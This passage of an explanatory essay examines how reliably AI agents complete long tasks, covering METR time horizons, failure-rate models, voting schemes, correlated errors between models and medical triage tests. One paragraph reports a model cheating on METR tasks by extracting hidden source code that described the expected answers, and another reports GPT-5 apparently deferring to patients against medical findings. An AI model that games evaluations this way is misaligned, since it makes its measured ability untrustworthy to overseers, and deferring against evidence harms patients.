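Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so for the same h, a flatter curve has a shorter 80% horizon.

A 50% chance of success at a given task length is an average, and the chance on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. It was closer to the imaginary Model B than a simple success rate would suggest.

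### Do AI agents have a half-life?

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simpler description, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of work that a task would take a human. This is the p^n model with minutes as steps, and it gives each agent a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

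Under this model, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon:

ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model Ord had data for, came fairly close. Its time horizons were 59 minutes at a 50% success rate and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25.

Claude Opus 4.5 did not fit the half-life model nearly as well. METR (2026) estimated its 50% horizon at 289 minutes on METR's original set of tasks. From that, the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27. Opus 4.5 could do some very long tasks but failed more short ones than the half-life model predicts.

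One AI model is weak evidence, especially as the 95% confidence interval for its 50% horizon ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. If the true 50% horizon were 110 minutes, the half-life model would predict an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, not far from the estimated 27 minutes. But Ord later abandoned the half-life model's assumption of a constant failure rate because of a pattern across many AI models.

### Does the risk of failure fall during a task?

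Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a curve that allows the failure rate to change as a task goes on. Its shape parameter, k, is 1 if the rate stays constant, below 1 if it falls and above 1 if it rises. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord reported that k was below 1 for every model, typically around 0.6. For people, it was about 0.37. He concluded that agents become less likely to fail the further they get.

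With k at 0.6, the 80% horizon should be about 0.15 of the 50% horizon. That gives 44 minutes for Opus 4.5, which is closer to 27 minutes but still too long. Ord wrote that this model puzzled him, because Hamilton's estimate of its k was similar to those for the other models.

An agent's failure rate can appear to fall during long tasks just because some tasks are harder than others of the same length. A real fall would be good news, since an agent that had survived the first hours would be fairly safe. Suppose instead that the failure rate is constant within each task, but half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of ten hours. The pooled results have a 50% horizon of 97 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 20, a ratio of 0.21 instead of the 0.32 that a single constant failure rate would give. The hard tasks produce most of the failures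 at short lengths, and the easy ones keep the success rate up at long lengths.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that we can't use METR's curves to tell these explanations apart. Whenever the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, as it was for Opus 4.5, a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates and a mixture of tasks with rising failure rates can both produce exactly the same curve.

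Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the failure rate falls as a task goes on. If every task has a constant failure rate, succeeding on both of two runs of a one-hour task is exactly as likely as succeeding on one run of a two-hour task, even if some tasks are much harder than others. If the rate falls during a task, the two one-hour successes should be less likely than the single two-hour success. Zhao made this comparison with METR's records of individual runs and found no model for which the data clearly pointed to a falling rate. For the five leading models in METR's older data, the results pointed to a rising rate.

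The second result is less certain. In the newer data, it disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. The method also assumes that runs are independent, that long and short tasks have the same mix of easy and hard ones, and that a two-hour task begins like a one-hour task. A better experiment would stop the same task at several points and run each version many times. Until someone does that, there is little reason to trust an agent more because it has worked for hours without an obvious mistake.

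### How slips on easy tasks distort the horizons

METR's fitting method may also explain part of the gap. The curve normally approaches 100% success very quickly as tasks get shorter, but AI models sometimes fail tasks that should take a person seconds or minutes. Fitting those failures flattens the whole curve, which pushes the 80% horizon down and the 50% horizon up.

In March, METR (2026) showed how strong this effect could be for Claude Opus 4.6 by changing the model's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, then refitting the curve. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, because a few failures on short tasks had made the model look more capable of long tasks.

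METR also found a mistake in its software that had made all the curves slightly too flat. Fixing it on 3 March lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and generally raised their 80% horizons. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from before the fix, so the gap between the predicted 93 minutes and the measured 27 may be overstated.

The human times are another source of error. When nobody had completed a task, METR relied on an expert's guess, and about one guess in five was off by more than a factor of four. If a task listed at ten minutes takes an hour, a failure on it is counted as a failure on an easy task. Errors like this also tend to lower the 80% horizon.

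These problems get worse at higher standards of reliability. For Opus 4.5, the half-life model implies a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while a METR-style curve through its two published horizons gives about seven seconds. Both are extrapolations. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. Ord calls these horizons "deeply uncertain" and notes that much useful work requires 99% reliability.

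### The newest horizons

The 50% horizons have kept growing, but METR does not have enough long tasks to measure them well. A larger set of 228 tasks in January 2026 raised the estimate for Opus 4.5 to 320 minutes. It included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours fell to just over seven when METR left out the tasks it had published, mostly because the model had done very well on a handful of those.

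Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks are that long, and METR now warns that any value above 16 hours is unreliable.

Cheating makes the numbers even harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

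In November, METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information, GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of these tasks doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

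Results from everyday work at OpenAI are less impressive. The company's agents complete 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. The Russian technology site iXBT gives these figures in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The results range from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models.

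These figures also allow a rough second test of the half-life model. Under the model, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so 46% should have fallen to 21%, but it fell only to 35%. In March, 23% should have fallen to about 5%, but it fell only to 13%. As with METR's tasks, success declines more slowly than a single half-life predicts, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks could again explain the difference.

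Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses company data to argue that METR's horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. The comparison shows that an agent with a benchmark horizon of a week can't necessarily take over a researcher's week of work, but it doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. Those tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas OpenAI's researchers rely on knowledge of their projects and can give agents harder work as the models improve.

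### How a model's own errors lead to more errors

A model can fail at a long task because it doesn't know what to do or because it fails to carry out a plan it already has. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues gave models the plan and the knowledge they needed, so the models only had to carry out the plan. Models still failed when the researchers made simple tasks longer.

Some of those failures were not independent, because models became more likely to make a mistake when the text in front of them contained their own earlier mistakes. The paper calls this effect self-conditioning. Difficulty with long texts didn't fully explain it. One plausible reason is that a text full of errors is more likely to continue with another one.

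Suppose a model gets 1% of steps wrong until its first error and 5% wrong afterwards. Its chance of completing 100 steps perfectly is still 37%, because self-conditioning begins only after the first error. But the average number of errors over 100 steps rises from 1 to about 2.5. Self-conditioning therefore makes a model most likely to make errors after it has already made one, which is when LeCun's critics expect it to repair the mistake.

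Larger models were no less prone to this effect, but models that reasoned before answering were less affected and could carry out much longer tasks in one go. That fits METR's view that models have become better at adapting to mistakes. A user of a weaker model could try starting a new conversation with a corrected version of the work, which removes the old errors from the input.

### Documents that get worse with each edit

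When someone asks a model to edit a document repeatedly, an error in one round becomes part of the input for the next. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), Laban and colleagues simulated this by giving 19 models long series of editing tasks in 52 fields, including programming, crystallography and music notation. By the end, after 20 interactions, three leading models of early 2026 (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had corrupted an average of 25% of the content, and the other models did worse.

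Laban and colleagues describe the errors as sparse but severe, so a document could come through several rounds unharmed and then lose something important. Checking a few early edits would often miss this. Even if the damage were spread evenly, losing 25% over 20 rounds would mean losing only about 1.4% in each, since 0.986^20 is about 0.75. A user who checked one round might then reasonably decide that the model was safe to use.

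The damage was greater in larger documents, in longer interactions, and when irrelevant files were present. Giving the models tools didn't help, which is surprising because a program can change one line of a file and leave the rest alone. The experiment simulated delegated work, so nobody corrected the early mistakes, as also happens when agents build on their own faulty code.

A user can limit the damage by keeping the original and comparing each new version with it. Software can list every changed line, so the user can find unrequested changes without rereading the whole document.

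### Removing errors by voting

Repeating each step and taking the majority answer, which helped with Model A, can catch random errors before they spread. For three independent attempts that are each right 99% of the time,

P(majority right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) ≈ 0.9997

Voting on every step in this way raises the chance of completing 100 steps from 37% to 97%. The vote has to come while the right answer is still the most common one. Voting only at the end would lower the chance to 30%, because each complete attempt succeeds only 37% of the time and at least two of the three must succeed.

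A system called MAKER used this idea to complete a task of a million steps without a single error, as described in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). It splits the task into single steps and keeps asking for answers to each step until one answer is ahead by k votes. If all the wrong attempts give the same wrong answer, the chance that it wins is

P(wrong answer wins) = 1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^k)

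For a model that is right 99% of the time, p / (1 − p) is 99, so each vote added to the required lead makes a wrong result about 99 times less likely. The required lead therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. With a lead of three votes, the model would complete a million steps about 36% of the time. With a lead of four, that rises to about 99%, and each step would take about four attempts on average. Even a model that gets one step in ten wrong could complete a million steps about 98% of the time with a lead of eight.

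Voting works only if the steps are tiny. If each vote covered 100 steps instead of one, a model with 99% accuracy per step would give the right answer only 37% of the time, and a common wrong answer could win. The software must also detect whether two answers agree. That is easy for a number or a single move in a puzzle, but two good paragraphs or programs will seldom match word for word.

Somebody also has to know how to divide the task into steps. METR chooses tasks that people can't easily split up, and it would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a problem nobody could have listed in advance. MAKER shows that random errors don't have to accumulate, but only for work that someone can break into small steps with answers that software can compare.

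### When different models make the same mistake

Voting can't remove systematic errors like Model B's. An obvious solution is to ask several different models and hope their weaknesses differ.

A vote among several models can miss errors because different models often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared hundreds of models and found that two models often gave the same answer even when both were wrong. Some of these pairs were closely related, such as two versions of Llama. But a model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors, so choosing the best models for a vote doesn't solve the problem.

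*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some agreement is inevitable when there are only a few options, and the vote also counted weak and strong models equally. A vote among the best few might have done better, but it would still have repeated any mistake that most of them shared.

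Even a small overlap in the models' errors has a large effect over many steps. Suppose three models are each right 99% of the time, and half of each model's errors are ones that all three make on the same steps. The majority is then wrong on at least 0.5% of steps. Over 100 steps, the majority gets every step right at most 61% of the time, compared with 97% if the errors were independent.

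## What does one small mistake tell you about the rest of the work?

In the early 1980s, the rock band Van Halen had a clause in its concert contracts that banned brown M&Ms backstage. David Lee Roth, the band's singer, later explained that the clause was a test. The contracts also contained long technical requirements, such as how much weight the stage had to bear, and a promoter who missed one could put people in danger. If Roth found a brown M&M, he concluded that the promoter hadn't read the contract properly, and the crew checked everything else.

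The brown M&Ms were harmless, but they were evidence that the stage might be weak, because careless reading could lead to both. Readers reason the same way when a typo in a report makes them doubt its figures. This reasoning works less well when a language model wrote the report, because its typos and wrong figures may have unrelated causes.

### A typo under Bayes's rule

Bayes's rule shows how much a typo should change a reader's mind. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of reports contain a serious error. When people write them, typos appear in 20% of the flawed reports and 5% of the sound ones. Then

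P(flawed | typo) = (0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 31%

Typos are four times as common in flawed reports, so finding one roughly triples the risk.

Now suppose that a model writes the reports. It makes serious errors just as often, but a typo appears in 1% of its reports whether or not the figures are right:

P(flawed | typo) = (0.10 × 0.01) / (0.10 × 0.01 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 10%

The reader learns nothing from the typo in the model's report, because the risk that the report is flawed is 10% with or without typos. Even for the human reports, the absence of typos lowers the risk only to 8.6%, since most flawed reports have no typos either.

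Stronger signs of quality can mislead readers more. Suppose that 10% of people's reports are flawed, and that muddled writing appears in 60% of the flawed reports and 10% of the sound ones. A clearly written report then has about a 5% chance of being flawed, half the overall rate. A reader who also halves the risk for a model that always writes clearly will underestimate it by half. Neat code that later fails can mislead a reviewer in the same way.

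The real figures for a particular model are hard to measure. If 1% of its reports contain a typo, 10% contain a serious error, and the two are unrelated, a reviewer would have to check about 1,000 reports to find one with both.

### How people judge a model from one answer

People seem fairly good at judging one another from such clues. Mercier (2026) found that participants accurately predicted how well another person would do at arithmetic, and cites growing evidence that people judge competence in a roughly Bayesian way. The question is whether people can judge AI models the same way.

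In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of people making this kind of judgement. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks, in subjects from law to logic puzzles.

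For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when they would. On average, it predicted a 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. In one case, it predicted that a correct answer to an easy question about colour would do little to change people's view of a model's ability in chemistry, but that a wrong answer would be more likely to change it.

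People also drew the wrong lesson from successes. Llama-2 70B, an open model from 2023, correctly worked out a quantity in an economics problem. Seeing a model do this made people more confident that it could handle a string of additions and multiplications, which Llama got wrong. Llama also kept track of players swapping positions in one football puzzle but failed at an almost identical one.

Misplaced confidence can make a better model worse to use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not simpler single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a user who has seen it solve a multivariable problem will probably trust it with single-variable ones too. If the user asks it 100 questions of each kind, a third of the answers will be wrong. A user who gives the first model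 only arithmetic gets no wrong answers.

To see whether real models had this problem, the researchers compared eight models' answers with what people would have expected, as simulated by BERT. If *b* is a person's confidence that the model will get a question right, then

score if the model is right = b

score if the model is wrong = α(1 − b)

They averaged these scores and divided by the highest possible average. The weight α depends on how sure users must be before they rely on a model. It is 1 for users who need to be 50% sure and 99 for users who need to be 99% sure. GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50% threshold but the worst at 99%, where it scored 0.379. Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, scored highest at 99%, with 0.392.

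Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can do worse when the stakes are high, but the result is weaker than it sounds. At the 99% threshold, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, so the score is close to the average doubt people had about the questions a model failed. The number of failed questions hardly affects the score, so a better model gains little by failing fewer. The gap of 0.013 also rests on only 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the results table gives no margin of error.

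All eight models date from 2023 or earlier, and users have since had years to discover where chatbots fail, so the ranking may not hold for current models or users. The survey better supports the more modest claim that people generalise about models in consistent ways and that these generalisations can be wrong.

### Does a silly mistake show a lack of understanding?

Some people go much further and conclude from a silly mistake that the model doesn't understand anything and gets hard questions right by imitation. Melanie Mitchell, a scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives a more careful version of this argument in The Yale Review. She leaves open whether models contain some internal picture of the world, but argues that their strange and inconsistent mistakes show that any such picture is unlike ours.

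Mitchell points out that one human skill often predicts similar skills, which is why an employer can learn something about a candidate from an exam. The exam also relies on assumptions that nobody has to state, such as that the candidate hasn't memorised large parts of the internet. A model may break these assumptions, so its score may not predict what the same score would predict for a person. It may also get answers right for the wrong reason. One neural network accurately classified photographs of skin lesions, but it relied partly on whether the picture included a ruler, as doctors' photographs of malignant lesions often did.

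The opposite view is that a silly mistake is only a slip. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence (what someone knows) from performance (what they do on a given occasion). A native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should make the same distinction before drawing conclusions from a machine's failure.

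His examples come from infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, which suggests that they expect it to fall. Their poor control of their hands hid what they knew. Researchers taught the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky sign language in case only his vocal tract kept him from learning to speak, but he never mastered its grammar, so he differed from humans in linguistic ability as well as anatomy.

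Firestone proposes giving machines human limits, giving people the machine's limits, or fitting the task to each. In one experiment, people looked at patterns of visual noise that an image classifier had confidently labelled as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. The mistake seems less absurd given that the classifier had to pick from a fixed list of labels. When people also had to choose from such labels, they agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict.

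His paper is about image classifiers, but the method also works for language models. A person given only the token numbers for "strawberry" would probably miscount the r's, and nobody would conclude that they couldn't count. The studies that found correct counts inside models that gave wrong answers resemble the experiments with staring babies, though a probe can find information that the model never uses.

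### Models that solve open problems and fail easy ones

Mitchell mentions that AI systems have helped people solve long-standing problems in mathematics. Open problems have no published solutions to copy, so recall is unlikely to explain all of this work. A miscounted letter therefore doesn't prove that a model can't do serious mathematics. These results are consistent with Mitchell's own claim, which is only that the systems' understanding isn't humanlike.

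*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) is evidence that failures on easy tasks aren't always slips. The test has 85 visual problems of 17 kinds, such as counting the separate regions in a picture or the loops in a tangle. Three people averaged 96.1%. At their highest effort settings, GPT-5.5 solved nine problems and Claude Fable 5 solved three. GPT-5.5 solved none in 11 of the 17 kinds. People who know the past tense of "swim" get it right nearly every time, so a model that almost never counts the loops correctly isn't just slipping.

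It might still have a limitation of the kind Firestone describes. People can trace a loop with their eyes and go back when they lose their place, while a model may have to rely on what it first took from the image. Researchers could test this by showing people each picture only briefly. If people's scores collapsed too, the difference in how people and models look at the picture would explain more of the gap than an inability to count.

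*RoboQuest* (2026) found a failure that fits both views. It tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on robot tasks, such as searching a room for several objects and putting them on a tray. The models failed most of the time, but they could reliably carry out the physical actions when given the information that the tasks had hidden. Missing evidence accounted for 43% to 46% of the failures, and wrong decisions for another 23% to 31%.

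Whether the failure counts as a slip depends on which ability the user needs. If the user can tell the robot where everything is, the failure matters little, and one could say the models had the skills but didn't use them. But a robot tidying an unfamiliar room has to find things, which requires knowing when to keep looking, so for that task the models lack a skill they need.

One practical way to test what a small mistake means is to remove the suspected obstacle and try again. If a model miscounts the r's in a word but gets them right after writing out the letters, the mistake is weak evidence about its other work. If it still fails, it may also fail at other tasks that need the same ability. For instance, listing the conditions first didn't help GPT-5.4 notice hidden requirements like the one in the car-wash question, which is a reason to distrust its practical advice but not its proofs.

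### Do AI mistakes cluster?

One mistake is evidence of others only if mistakes tend to occur together. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue that this is true of human errors but not of AI errors. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and will often admit to not knowing calculus. They write that a language model might be as likely to fail at calculus as to propose that cabbages eat goats, and that it sounds as confident when it is wrong as when it is right.

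Many safeguards depend on knowing when people make mistakes. Casinos rotate their dealers because people get careless after doing the same task for too long, and hospital staff count the instruments after an operation. Models don't get tired, so rotation wouldn't help, but people can check them by asking the same question ten times in slightly different words.

Later evidence supports part of this argument. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, compared how hard each task was for AI agents with how long it would take a skilled person.

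| Time for a skilled person | Share of tasks that were hard for agents |
|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 44.4% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 57.4% |
| Over 2 hours | 76.3% |

If agents' failures were spread evenly, these shares would be about the same. The agents had more trouble with tasks that take people longer, but human difficulty only weakly predicts agent difficulty, because nearly half of the quick tasks were also hard for the agents. Many of those involve something people do easily, such as closing a pop-up window that moves. An agent that sees only occasional screenshots can't do this reliably.

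Errors also cluster around the pictures in Humanity's First Exam and the improbable messages in GPT-4's cipher test. AI mistakes look random to people partly because they cluster around things that people rarely notice, such as how common a sentence is on the web. Someone who sorts them by school subject might see no pattern. A user who knows about such a cluster can learn from a single mistake.

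Schneier and Sanders also accept that people share some of these oddities. Rewording a survey question can change people's answers, just as rewording a prompt can change a model's. Their claim about confidence is somewhat out of date, since newer models are better calibrated, but a model's stated confidence is still a poor guide to which of its answers to check.

### When an average score misstates a model's value

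An economist's model makes this idea of nearby mistakes more precise. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, arranges all possible tasks along a line. At some random points on the line, the AI knows the right answer. Between two known points, it has to estimate, like a bridge that sags between its pylons. If a task lies at distance *a* from the known point on one side and *b* from the one on the other, the expected squared error is

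error = a × b / (a + b)

The error is zero at a known point and greatest halfway between two known points. Its average over the gap between them is one-sixth of the gap's length, so the average error is larger in wider gaps.

Suppose a bridge alternates between spans of two metres and eight metres. The average span is five metres, but a walker spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average the walker experiences is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A user who can tolerate gaps of up to six metres would accept the bridge based on the first average but should refuse it based on the second. When points are placed at random, a user's average error is twice the average you get by counting every gap equally.

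Doubling the number of pylons halves every span, so the short spans become one metre and the long ones four metres. The user makes smaller errors, but long spans still make up 80% of the distance. Gans uses this to explain why surprising failures persist as models improve. Seeing where the pylons are would help the user more than doubling their number, because the user could then rely on the AI on the short spans and avoid it on the long ones. Learning where they are by trial and error is slow when tasks differ in many ways.

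If a benchmark already samples tasks the way users do, its average matches their experience and the bridge exaggerates the problem. A later version of the paper, *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), states more generally that a model does worse in use than on a benchmark exactly when an organisation's most common tasks are the ones the model handles worst.

Suppose a model gets 99% of summaries, 98% of emails and 80% of tables right. It would score 92% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each. If a company uses it for tables 80% of the time and splits the rest evenly, 84% of the work will be correct. For a company that mostly wants summaries, the figure is 97%. Gans therefore wants providers to publish a score for each category of task, so that customers can calculate an average for their own work.

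In his bridge analogy, a large error suggests that the task lies in a wide gap between pylons, which makes other tasks in the same gap riskier. The error gives no information about tasks beyond the next pylon, because the gaps are independent of one another. Users, however, can't see where tasks and pylons sit on the bridge. Single-variable and multivariable calculus seem close together to a person, but a model might have a pylon between them.

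### Mapping the peaks and valleys

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed drawing part of the map. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, compare a model with people on each kind of task by calculating

z = (model's score − average human score) / standard deviation of human scores

They limit z to the range from −3 to 3, so that one superhuman skill doesn't outweigh the rest. The model's jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these values. A model that is better than people by the same amount at everything, or worse by the same amount at everything, scores zero.

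Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 on a mathematics competition where the human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5, which put it 1.99 standard deviations above the average. On a set of visual puzzles, it scored 41% against 64.2% for people, or 1.02 standard deviations below the average. The index, here equal to half the gap between those two z-scores, was 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was 2.29 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and 0.47 above it on the puzzles. It improved on both tests but more on the puzzles, so the index fell to 0.91.

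Morris and colleagues stress that this is only an illustration, and two tasks are far too few to describe a model. A profile with one bar for mathematics would combine proofs with counting, and could hide the contrast that puzzles users. The index also does not measure consistency. Even so, a published profile could correct the mistake that worries the researchers most, which is that users see a model's strongest abilities and overestimate its weakest ones.

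### Which small mistakes are worth worrying about

A small mistake tells you about the rest of the work when it has the same cause as the mistakes you're worried about. In 2026, arXiv, a site where scientists post papers before peer review, adopted a rule based on this idea. The site suspends authors for a year if a paper contains clear evidence that they didn't check what a language model wrote. Examples include references to papers that don't exist and a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers (CERN Courier, 2026). Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computing section, explained that such evidence "means we can't trust anything in the paper" (Times Higher Education, *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'*).

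A leftover instruction shows that nobody read the text carefully, and an author who missed it could also have missed a false result. It is weak evidence of how good the model is. Suppose that authors fail to check 5% of papers, and that leftover instructions appear in 2% of those but in only one in 10,000 of the others. A paper with a leftover instruction then has a 91% chance of being unchecked, compared with 4.9% for a paper without one. Looking for these instructions can therefore identify careless authors, but it doesn't show that the remaining papers are sound.

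A model's own mistakes can work the same way. If it misreads one column of a table, every total based on that column is suspect. An undefined name in a program suggests that the model didn't read the file where the name should have been defined, and it may have guessed about other things in that file. In late August 2025, a stray Thai word in one of Claude's English answers was a good reason to check its code, because the same server fault was also causing syntax errors. An early mistake in a long task can also be a warning, whatever caused it, because a model's errors can make further errors more likely.

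A user can plant a test, as Van Halen did, but it has to be one that would fail for the same reason as the mistake the user is worried about. A user who worries that the software cut off the end of a long contract can ask for a detail from the last page, though a correct answer doesn't show that the model read the third page accurately. Banning brown M&Ms would be a poor test for a model, because a model can follow that instruction perfectly and still get the weight of the stage wrong.

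## Can such systems be relied on where mistakes are costly?

Current models can do useful work where mistakes could do serious harm, but there is little evidence that they can do it without human supervision. In tests, dramatic wording in a patient's message has changed the medical advice a model gave. Lawyers have submitted court filings that cited cases invented by a model. Showing that serious errors are rarer than one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests drawn from real use, and developers have to repeat the tests when the model changes. Most protection therefore has to come from safeguards around the model, and each safeguard has gaps.

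### Typos and dramatic wording in patients' messages

Roughly 14% of health search queries contain typos, according to research cited in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested whether such details affect medical advice by changing patients' messages in nine ways that kept the medical facts the same. The changes included typos, extra spaces and more colourful language, such as slang or dramatic expressions. Four models, including GPT-4, then answered each version three times.

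A model's advice can vary even when the message stays the same, so the researchers measured how often the advice changed when they asked again, and subtracted that rate. The table shows what remained, in percentage points, for advice on whether patients should look after themselves at home.

| Change to the message | Advice changed either way | Changed to self-care | Changed to self-care wrongly |
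|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Average of all nine changes | 7.3 | 4.6 | 4.1 |

The last column covers only messages that the researchers could compare with a doctor's answer, so it can exceed the column before it. Typos made the advice less stable, but the shift towards self-care was too small to distinguish from chance. Colourful language had a larger effect. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* overstates the result when it reports a 7 to 9 percent increase in self-care suggestions, because those figures count changes in both directions.

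*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the group's next study, compared five models with ten doctors. It tested changes of tone and gender but not typos. On the original messages, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of doctors 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual doctors did (90.5%). GPT-4o's score fell by 10 points when the message used colourful language.

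This time, the models were too cautious, recommending unnecessary visits and tests more often than the doctors did. Changing the wording often made this worse. Both studies found that wording affects the advice, but they differ on whether it makes the advice too cautious or not cautious enough.

A rewritten message may also describe a slightly different illness, so the researchers looked separately at cases in which the doctors' majority advice stayed the same after the rewrite. GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points on average, and Qwen2.5-32B lost 13. The doctors' accuracy barely changed, but that is a weak comparison because the researchers had picked cases in which the doctors' majority advice stayed the same.

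### What newer models get wrong in medicine

None of those models is current, and there is little evidence about how typos affect newer systems. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) tested one such system, which looks up the results of clinical trials. Brand names, abbreviations and lower-case text changed its accuracy by at most 1.3 points, but a typing error in a clinical term lowered it by 5.9 points, probably because a misspelled term no longer matches the entry in the table.

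Contradictions can cause more trouble than spelling errors. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2026) tested models on cases in which the patient's account conflicted with the medical findings. One patient denied drinking, although blood tests pointed to liver damage from alcohol. GPT-5 abandoned nine, or 27%, of the diagnoses or judgements it had made correctly without the conflict, compared with 6% for a DeepSeek model. The researchers suspect that training to be agreeable made GPT-5 defer to the patient, but they didn't test this. With only 40 cases, the size of the gap is uncertain. The same models reversed only about 5% of their correct answers when judging which problem was more urgent.

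In August 2026, *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues) tested six newer systems, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on 50 written cases in Chinese. The systems had to separate emergencies from cases that could wait for an appointment or needed only observation at home. Each system answered every case three times, and 89% of the answers were correct. Two urologists judged that 28 of the 900 answers, or 3.1%, contained a dangerous error that could cause delay, harm or unsafe self-treatment.

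Asking a system the same question three times sometimes changed its advice. All three answers agreed on the level of urgency in 78% to 96% of cases, depending on the system. Four systems recognised all 25 emergencies every time, but Claude recommended something less urgent at least once for three of them.

Other tests of urgency give very different results. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's health product recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but missed cases such as a dangerous complication of diabetes. Playing down the symptoms multiplied the odds of less urgent advice by 11.7, according to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates.

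Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) attribute triage failures to the test format in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*. The test made the system choose one of four letters and did not let it ask clarifying questions. Their objection is reasonable because a real user can answer follow-up questions, but a chatbot still has to recognise that it needs to ask them.

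*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found that the answer format made only a modest difference to accuracy, which was 53% when the chatbots had to choose a category and 59% when they gave a one-sentence recommendation. In their one-sentence recommendations, the chatbots recognised 96% of emergencies. Their advice was too urgent 40% of the time and not urgent enough 1.4% of the time, so nearly all of their errors were on the cautious side.

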